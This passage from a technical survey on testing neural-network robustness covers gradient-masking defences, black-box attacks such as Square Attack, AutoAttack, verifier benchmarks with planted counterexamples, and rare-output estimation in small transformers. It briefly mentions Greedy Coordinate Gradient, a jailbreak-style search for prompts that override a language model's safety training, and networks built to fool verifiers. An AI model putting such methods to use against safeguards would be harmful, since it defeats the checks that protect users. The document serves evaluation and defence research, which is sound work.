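| 0 to just under 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.5 | −0.05 |

A fifth of the allowed inputs are still violations, but the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. Estimating the slope from outputs also fails if the tester moves x by only 0.001. Random sampling finds a violation in five tries on average, but it would not work for an image in which thousands of pixels have to change together.

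A tester with the weights can get past the rounding. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) run the defended network forward as usual, but replace the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the example, the tester computes the gradient as if rounding left x unchanged. The slope is then −1 again, and 14 steps of 0.03 take PGD from 0 to 0.42, which is a violation.

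One defence, thermometer encoding, worked much like this staircase. It turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers tested it with a gradient attack adapted to the encoding, which could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut these figures to 0% and 30%. With adversarial training alone, accuracy was 47%, so adding the encoding had made the adversarially trained network easier to fool.

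In the developers' own tests, images designed to fool a different network reduced the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack that didn't use the classifier's weights had worked better than one that did.

Rounding meant to save memory can also make gradients misleading. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how gradients can appear to vanish in heavily quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision to run on small devices. An attacker can get around this by computing gradients on a full-precision copy.

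### Other ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, leaving out those with formal proofs. Seven relied on gradients that were hard to use, and the team's new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially.

Some of the seven defences added randomness. One resized each image at random and added a random border, so a single gradient described only one of many possible versions. Its developers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, but averaging the gradient over many random versions reduced this to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, first "cleaned" the image with a long chain of computations, through which gradients tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. BPDA bypassed the chain and reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

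Gradients can also vanish because of rounding. PGD usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right label's probability. Its gradient shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1. If the right label's score exceeds every other score by 110, the other labels have probabilities of about e⁻¹¹⁰ or less, too small for a standard 32-bit number. The computer stores them as zero, so the gradient is exactly zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 makes the gradient usable again and doesn't change the predicted label.

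In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a CIFAR-10 network with misleading gradients and showed that rescaling its scores gave a much more accurate result. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that makes rescaling unnecessary. DLR divides the right label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by a constant has no effect.

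Recent papers still report misleading gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data. These classifiers often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and the paper overcame the zero gradients with a modified DLR loss. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) cites work that identifies rounding errors in gradients as a basic reason gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

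### Changing random squares

An attack that ignores gradients avoids all of these problems, provided it can find failures in a reasonable number of queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, present one that needs only the network's scores, a form of grey-box access. When each colour value may change by up to ε, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by ε at random.
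2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original values.
3. Run the network. Keep the change if the right label's lead has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 by 224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3. Every change is as large as allowed, so small flat areas don't stop the search. On the staircase, the search would jump straight to 0.5, where the label is wrong.

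Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on three undefended ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 0.05. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for the other two. Estimating even one full gradient from a classifier's outputs would take far more queries.

Much of this efficiency comes from the squares. When the same number of pixels were scattered at random and each raised or lowered independently, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. These networks apply filters to small square patches of an image, so changing neighbouring pixels together has a larger effect.

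The attack also did well on a defended network. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST classifier to resist a limited change in every pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead limited the total straight-line distance, and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under attack. A lower figure means that the attack found more failures. The last three methods in the table use only scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image:

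| Attack | Distance 2.0 | Distance 2.5 | Distance 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a distance of 2.5, a tester who ran PGD from 100 starting points would have reported that the network withstood attack on 36% of images, when the true figure was at most 2.4%. SignHunter, which tried only a restricted set of extreme changes, did worse than a single run of PGD even though it ignores gradients.

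### Running both kinds of attack

Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three gradient attacks in a package called AutoAttack. Two of the gradient attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other DLR. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between labels. Each gradient attack runs for 100 steps, and the DLR version and FAB repeat this for nine wrong labels. Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

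Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten percentage points lower than the developers had reported for 13 of the 49 defended networks tested that had no random components. The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks from defences that Mądry, Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and Chan published with their colleagues. The attacks could change each colour value by up to about 8 levels out of 255. These 2020 results are useful for comparing attacks but not as a guide to today's best defences.

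| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

On Pang's network, PGD found almost nothing with the cross-entropy loss but defeated the network completely with the DLR loss, so the problem was the choice of loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found failures on most images. A tester who ran only Square Attack and PGD with cross-entropy might wrongly conclude that gradients were useless on this network.

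Xiao's network is a better example of an output-only search beating gradients. Its defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which activations are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient is a poor guide to the scores a short distance away. Square Attack, the output-only search, reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of the three gradient attacks reduced it only to 32.34%. This was the only one of 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this distance on which Square Attack found the most failures, but on nine MNIST networks it found the most on eight and tied for the most on the other.

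Black-box attacks can also miss weaknesses that gradient attacks find. On Chan's network, Square Attack left 71% robust accuracy and FAB 58%, while both versions of PGD left almost none. Square Attack also did badly on a network with random components, where noise in the scores makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. It left 79% robust accuracy and PGD with cross-entropy 49%, even though Croce and Hein averaged each score over 20 runs. To limit computation, they allowed Square Attack only 1,000 steps.

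### Fuzzing towards the boundary

DeepSearch, a fuzzer by Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019), also uses only scores. It sets each pixel in turn to its lowest or highest allowed value, records which direction reduces the correct label's lead, and then applies all the helpful changes together. If the label stays the same, it repeats the process from the new image.

The fuzzer needs four queries to find a violation in the toy network. Label 2 leads by 5 at the starting point (0, 1), by 1.08 at (0.16, 1) and by 4.2 at (0, 0.84). Both changes reduce the lead, so the fuzzer combines them and reaches the violation at (0.16, 0.84).

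Testing every pixel separately would take too many queries on a real image, so DeepSearch starts with blocks of pixels and splits them into quarters if it finds no failure. It adapts this idea from Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, whose attack was its closest rival. Each search could use up to 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 10,000 on ImageNet. Colour values could change by 8 levels out of 255. The query counts are averages over successful searches:

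| Network | DeepSearch: success | DeepSearch: queries | Moon and colleagues: success | Moon and colleagues: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% | 247 | 100% | 339 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 47.7% | 963 | 47.4% | 1,228 |
| SVHN, undefended | 100% | 229 | 100% | 337 |
| SVHN, defended | 83.1% | 1,808 | 78.9% | 2,174 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 99.3% | 561 | 98.3% | 660 |

Starting with blocks made a large difference. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, DeepSearch needed 2,292 queries on average when it began with single pixels.

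That network appears to be the Mądry network that Croce and Hein tested. Their figures imply that PGD with cross-entropy found failures on 48.6% of the images the network had labelled correctly, close to DeepSearch's 47.7%. But if every unsuccessful DeepSearch run used all 20,000 queries, DeepSearch averaged about 10,900 queries per image, while PGD's 100 steps take about as much computation as 200 queries. On a network with usable gradients, DeepSearch therefore needed roughly 50 times as much computation as PGD to find about as many failures.

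Later work also suggests that imitating a gradient is not always the best use of queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) evolved a population of guesses about the gradient's signs and reported success rates comparable to a white-box attack's. In *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, a preliminary study of five classifiers, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) found it more effective to evolve the pixel changes directly.

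### Repairing the gradient

Defenders of white-box testing can rightly reply that these failures come from the attack method, not from access to the weights. A tester with the weights can change the loss, average out randomness or use BPDA, and can still run any black-box search, such as Square Attack.

Gradient attacks can sometimes overcome misleading gradients with more computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, on one defended MNIST network, PGD left 62.4% robust accuracy when run from one starting point but 4.1% when run from 10,000. The black-box Square Attack left 6.1% after a single run of up to 20,000 queries, so PGD needed far more computation to match it.

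In other cases, the tester has to understand the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how known techniques defeated all 13 defences studied. Almost all the developers had already tried attacks designed for their own defence, but had still overestimated its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13. They also found that attacks using only scores or labels sometimes handled a difficult loss better than gradient-based attacks did.

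Repairing a misleading gradient may also depend little on access to the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a later attack on k-winners-take-all that used 400 PGD steps and averaging to estimate the gradient better. Averaging over nearby points smooths out jumps in the scores, and a tester who sees only the scores can do this too, though it takes more queries.

The tester must first notice that something is wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

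- One large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without the weights beats one that uses them.
- Removing the limit on changes does not bring the success rate to 100%.
- Random sampling finds failures that gradients miss.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not show that a defence is sound.

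Gradients still mislead testers in recent evaluations. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, resisted attacks using gradients computed through the whole defence but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, designed to produce realistic images, resisted both black-box attacks and BPDA. Exact gradients were usually the best or nearly the best way to attack it, but with larger changes to the image, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better.

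AutoAttack remains a common check, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it to look for misleading gradients in a new defence. But *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* introduces a separate attack for defences that add dummy labels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that no single procedure yet covers fixed, random, multimodal and agentic systems. *Auto-ART* also cites work showing that earlier tests of defences based on diffusion models computed the gradients incorrectly.

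A check that doesn't use gradients may still fail for the same reason as one that does. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests classifiers that compare an input with training examples, as well as two small neural networks. It uses an attack called SPSA, which estimates slopes from outputs. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of classifier, and the paper concludes that only that type had misleading gradients. But SPSA measured slopes over steps of at most 0.001, so it would have missed the staircase for the same reason as PGD. Square Attack would be a more independent check because it makes larger jumps.

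A proof can put an upper limit on how many violations the attacks missed. For the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's test, a verifier had proved that at least 93.32% of images were safe within the allowed distance. AutoAttack's four attacks found no violation for 93.96%, so they missed violations on at most 0.64% of the images.

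## Counterexamples planted where gradient attacks do not find them

On most networks, a verifier can prove far less than it did on that MNIST classifier. Attacks find nothing, the verifier runs out of time, and nobody knows whether a violation exists. Without known violations, it is also hard to check the verifiers. In the 2023 verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported that every problem was safe in a set that used vision transformers, which are image classifiers built much like language models. No other tool found a violation to contradict it, but its verdicts later proved unreliable because of a fault in how it used an outside solver.

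Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to fail at points chosen in advance. Their 26 small networks contain 206 planted violations that strong attacks did not find. A verifier that reports a region containing one of these violations as safe must be wrong.

### Planting a violation

Each network takes 10, 25 or 75 input values and chooses between two labels. The inputs and their labels are random. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 inputs and allowed every value to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. Near ten of the inputs, they chose a point for the network to misclassify. The other ten have no planted violation, so a developer can't score well by answering "violation" every time.

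The training had two aims. One was to make each chosen point fail, but only just. At that point, the loss is

max(0, right label's score − wrong label's score + 0.01)

If the right label leads by 0.10, the loss is 0.11. The loss reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, and training then stops widening that lead. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps widening it, which made the planted points easier for attacks to find.

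The other aim was to remove every failure that an attack could find, using adversarial training with PGD around all 20 inputs. Each round of this training normally uses only the newest altered inputs, but here, fixing the network in one place often broke what it had already learned in another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on a sliding window of altered inputs from the last 300 rounds.

Both techniques were necessary. When training used both, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted violations stayed hidden on each of four networks. Without the margin loss, at most 1.2 stayed hidden on average, and with a window of one or ten rounds, none did.

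All 260 chosen points became real violations. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region again with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and with AutoAttack. They dropped the 54 cases in which an attack succeeded, leaving 206. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, so the remaining violations had escaped a black-box search as well as the gradient attacks.

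The violations are hard to find because they occupy very little space. In one network with 25 inputs, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly labelled input, while each input value could change by up to 0.5. If the failing region around a planted point were a cube reaching that far in every direction, a random sample would land in it about once in 10⁸² tries. The real region probably extends further in some directions, but random sampling would still have almost no chance of finding it. Gradients also help little if the scores slope towards the region only very close to it.

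### Bounding and splitting

A complete verifier doesn't need a gradient that leads to the violation, because it bounds the network's output over whole regions of inputs. When the bounds are too loose, it can split a region by input values or by whether a neuron is on or off.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 applies the ReLU to x, and neuron 2 applies it to −x. The right label's lead is 1.5 minus the two activations. The verifier works as follows:

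1. **Bound every layer.** Each activation is between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This leaves room for a violation.
2. **Split on a neuron's state.** Neuron 1 is either on, which means x is at least 0, or off, which means x is at most 0.
3. **Bound each case again.** If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 must be off. The lead is then 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If neuron 1 is off, the lead is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5.
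4. **Discard the cases proved safe, and split any that remain.** Here both cases are safe and nothing remains, so the network has no violation.

The first bound was too loose because it allowed both neurons to reach 1 at once, which no input can cause.

Now suppose neuron 2 counts double, so the lead is 1.5 minus neuron 1's activation minus twice neuron 2's. The case with neuron 1 on is still safe. With neuron 1 off, the lead is 1.5 + 2x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1 and violates the property. PGD starting from x = 0.5 would miss this violation because it would follow the slope to x = 1, where the right label still leads by 0.5. A few random restarts would find the violation in this example, but Zhou and colleagues' filter had already tried 1,000 restarts.

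Better bounds reduce the need to split. α,β-CROWN bounds each activation with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the original example, neuron 1's activation is at most (1 + x)/2 and neuron 2's is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the lead is at least 0.5 and no split is needed. The tool also uses gradients, but to adjust the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible.

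Splitting on neurons leads to the same rapid growth in on-off patterns as following a network path by path, and the largest SoundnessBench networks have more than 4,000 hidden neurons. The verifier can discard many patterns early, but it may not discard enough. When a network has few inputs, the verifier can split on those instead.

### A hundred seconds per problem

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. They published percentages, which convert to the counts below. Marabou's counts are ranges because its percentages are averages over several networks.

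| Verifier | Problems it could run | Violations found | Wrongly reported safe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | 10 | 186 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | 7 | 192 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 6 | 10 | 190 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 10 | 4 | 192 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 3 to 12 | 29 | 165 to 174 |
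| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 3 to 21 | 0 | 165 to 183 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no answer on about nine problems in ten, even though the largest of these networks has only about three million weights. When they did answer, they were wrong about as often as they were right. With a limit of 100 seconds, the weights were therefore of little use for finding these violations, whether the tester followed gradients or split regions. A complete verifier's guarantee applies only if it has enough time and contains no errors.

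### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The verification competition has since adopted SoundnessBench, with new networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 50 problems. NeuralSAT found 30 violations and reported 12 problems safe. CORA found none and reported 18 safe.

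The 2026 set had two networks, listed at 1.7 million weights and about 12,000 input values. Its time limits add up to 2.5 hours for 60 problems, or 150 seconds each on average. The tools found violations in 45 problems and proved 14 safe, leaving one unresolved. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Violations found | Proved safe | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
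| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| N2v | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 | 49 |

A tool gets a penalty for a wrong verdict or for a missing or invalid counterexample. NeuralSAT's eight penalties were all on problems where another tool found a violation. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on the unresolved problem, so it probably submitted an input that failed the organisers' check.

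α,β-CROWN took between 20 and 30 seconds to find 40 of its 45 violations, and 113 seconds for the slowest. The safe problems were much easier, and CORA proved each of them in about a second. Vibecheck, which came second in the whole competition, was usually faster than α,β-CROWN at finding violations. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The comparison with SuperSimple best shows the difference between following gradients and analyzing whole regions. SuperSimple runs a plain PGD attack, then computes bounds once without splitting. It has the same access to the weights as α,β-CROWN and computes bounds with the same library, but it found none of the 45 violations. The comparison isn't perfect, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN may have found some of the violations with a stronger attack rather than by splitting.

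α,β-CROWN also had a home advantage. Its own team proposed SoundnessBench for the competition, and some of its developers had helped create the original. Its rise from at most 10 violations out of 206 to 45 out of 45 doesn't measure progress either, since the networks and time limits were different.

### Planted and ordinary violations

SoundnessBench can't show how often gradient attacks miss failures in ordinary networks. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to resist PGD and then removed every case in which an attack succeeded, so the attacks fail 100% of the time by design. The planted points are also unusual because every input value is changed by at least 98% of the allowed amount, so a tester who knew this could ignore most of the region.

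The rest of the 2026 competition suggests that such violations are uncommon. Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations with plain PGD, about 85% as many as the 1,182 found by α,β-CROWN. However, the competition's problems aren't a random sample of real failures, and the developers of several problem sets deliberately removed violations that PGD could find.

Even a search that used only the network's outputs, without its weights, did well on many of the other problems. SobolBox spreads test points evenly through the allowed region, then improves the most promising ones using the network's output scores. On ten of the 11 problem sets it entered, it found 152 violations, compared with 165 for α,β-CROWN. On the other set, which had sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and a limit of 20 seconds, SobolBox found 203 violations and α,β-CROWN found 662. The 11 sets were chosen to suit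 SobolBox, many of them have few inputs, and they did not include SoundnessBench.

Only tools that analyse the weights can prove that no violation exists, and such proofs become harder as networks grow. One 2026 set of problems used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Their developer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per problem, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. It failed to finish 6.6% of the problems on one CIFAR-10 network and 14.3% on a wider version of it.

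What a verifier has to prove can matter more than the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, with an average limit of 20 minutes. On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights, it proved only 123 of 200 with a limit of 100 seconds. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change and leave out the cases that are easiest to prove.

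### When the verifier is wrong

SoundnessBench's first success was finding a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. Some image networks have average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across the image and replace the values inside it with their average. The library's code treated every window as if it moved by its own width, so it calculated incorrect bounds, without warning, when a window moved by a different amount. As a result, both tools reported unsafe networks as safe, and comparing them might only have made the wrong answer look more convincing. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

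A verifier can have a serious fault and still pass the benchmark on some networks. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input range and the bounds inside the network. On four of the networks, neither tool wrongly reported a problem safe until the ranges had shrunk by at least 26%. The researchers also made the tools discard some of the new regions unchecked after each split, and no wrong verdict appeared until the tools discarded at least 38% of them.

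A verdict can also depend on how a computer rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on hardware that orders the operations differently, which can change the verdict when a planted violation is this close to the boundary.

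This affected the 2025 results. The organisers reran each violating input on their own machines and at first counted it against other tools only if the output broke the requirement with no numerical tolerance. Under that rule, NeuralSAT and CORA received points for the 12 and 18 SoundnessBench problems they had reported safe. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, a difference too small to matter in almost any application, the number of wrong results across the main track rose by exactly 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA.

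An attacker can also exploit rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested. A verifier's mathematics can be correct for exact numbers and still fail to describe the network as it runs. Szász and colleagues argue that guaranteeing the behaviour of the deployed network takes much more computation.

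Developers have begun to test the verifiers themselves. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, runs sample inputs through the network and checks that every result falls within the bounds it has calculated. A result outside those bounds exposes a bug, so ordinary output testing can help check a white-box analysis. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) examines the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that splits regions. It describes that part in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and then fuzzes the actual Python code.

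Such checks do not always settle whether a verdict is correct. On the 200 vision-transformer problems in 2026, ACT reported every one safe, while the next best tool proved 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full points. Its verdicts may be right, but Marabou made its false claims on this set in 2023, and the set's designers had removed most of the cases with violations that an attack could find. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check. A tool could then earn points for a problem that no rival had solved without anyone having to trust its code.

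## Estimating very rare outputs from inside small networks

When a tester has neither a proof of safety nor a counterexample, the most useful number may be the probability that an input from a stated distribution causes a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether a tester who can see inside the network can estimate very small probabilities better than random sampling does. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights.

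### One next token out of 48,262

The experiment used three small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with one, two and four layers. Each takes a text of 21 to 34 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to each of 48,262 possible next tokens. The model's output is the highest-scoring token, so the same text always produces the same output. Wu and Hilton counted a text as a hit if the output was a particular target token. The targets are harmless and stand in for outputs that a developer would want to rule out.

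The texts came from eight distributions that pick each random token independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another Spanish word fragments, and another Python code that starts with "if". A fourth follows a pattern such as "A for American R for Return C for crack", with random words after the letters.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many random samples, a tester has a 48% chance of seeing a target at least once if its probability is 10⁻⁵, and a one in 15,000 chance if its probability is 10⁻⁹.

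### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which hits, the inputs that produce the target output, are more common, then weights each hit to correct for the change in distribution. Suppose a model reads three tokens and gives the target output only if all three are "red". Each token is independently "red" with probability 1/100, so the target output has a probability of one in a million. If the tester instead draws "red" half the time, one text in eight is a hit. Hits are then 125,000 times as common as under the original distribution, so the tester counts each as 1/125,000 of a hit. If 10 texts out of 80 are hits, the estimate is 10/(80 × 125,000), or one in a million.

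If a text x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each hit counts as p(x)/q(x). The estimate is then correct on average as long as the new distribution can produce every hit.

A single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose three "blue" tokens in a row also trigger the answer, and each token is "blue" with probability 1/50. The true probability is then nine in a million, and eight of those nine come from "blue". If the new distribution draws "blue" only once in 1,000 tokens, three in a row come up once in a billion texts. Each such hit would count as 8,000 hits, which makes the estimate correct on average, but a tester who draws 80 texts almost certainly won't see one. The estimate will then be about one in a million, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results that it is too low.

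### Two ways to follow gradients

The difficulty is to find a distribution that favours the right texts. Wu and Hilton used gradients to do this in two ways.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position in the text separately. For every position and every possible token, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much placing that token there would change the target's score. ITGIS averages these estimates over many texts, multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T), and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here s is the average and T controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring tokens. With T = 1, a token with s = 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely before rescaling. ITGIS starts from the original distribution and updates the averages after each of 256 batches of 256 texts.

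ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's score is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token at either position raises the score on average.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it changes one text step by step:

1. Pick a random position in the current text.
2. Use the gradient at that position to propose a replacement token, favouring tokens that seem likely to raise the target's score.
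3. Accept or reject the new text by a rule that, over time, makes the walk visit each text in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(score/T).
4. Repeat from step 1. Discard the first third of the walk and use the rest for the estimate.

Wu and Hilton adapted the second step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training. They point out that any method of finding failures can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. ITGIS and MHIS can also be used to find failures, since every hit they count is a real text that produces the target.

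### Turning n samples into n²

An importance sampler gives an estimate above zero only if it finds an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No feasible search will find an input with a particular hash, but a tester who knows what the model computes can estimate that hash's probability at about 2⁻²⁵⁶, because the function's outputs behave like random 256-bit strings.

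They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which uses the activations on ordinary texts to estimate how often a hit would occur. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to calculate how often the gap would close.

The other version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each text's final activations into two parts and recombines them. Suppose each part is a single number and the target appears when the two add up to more than 6. Three texts give (3, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 0), with sums of 4, 4 and 1, so none produces the target. But if the two parts vary independently, any first number can be paired with any second number. Of the nine possible pairs, only 3 and 4 add up to more than 6, so the target's estimated probability is 1/9.

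In the real models, the final activations are 512 numbers, which QLD rescales so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the smallest shift from the average that would make the model output the target. It splits each text's activations into a first part, which lies along the direction of that shift, and a second part, which is everything else. Pairing every first part with every second part from 65,536 texts gives about 4.3 billion pairs. For each second part, QLD can calculate which range of first parts would produce the target, so it doesn't have to check the pairs one by one.

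QLD's gain over blind sampling depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In an idealised case with a probability of 10⁻⁹, QLD needs about 32,000 samples if the parts contribute equally and about 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, it needs a billion, the same as blind sampling.

QLD also assumes that the two parts are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If large values of both parts never occur together in real texts, QLD counts pairs that no text can produce, so its estimate is too high.

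### Which method came closest

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
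| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents blind sampling, which would seldom find the rare output. Both gradient methods beat QLD at every model size, and the bell-curve method hardly helped. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model and MHIS was best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

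Even the best estimates were rough. By a second measure, the squared error of the logarithm, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about five on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the constant guess. Results also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the "A for American" texts, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. On Spanish, ITGIS did better, with a loss of 1.66 compared with 2.19 for MHIS. On hexadecimal characters, no method had a loss below 2.08.

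With far more than 65,536 sampled texts, QLD's loss fell but then levelled off above that of the importance samplers. An uneven split matters less with more samples, so the remaining error must come mostly from the assumption of independence.

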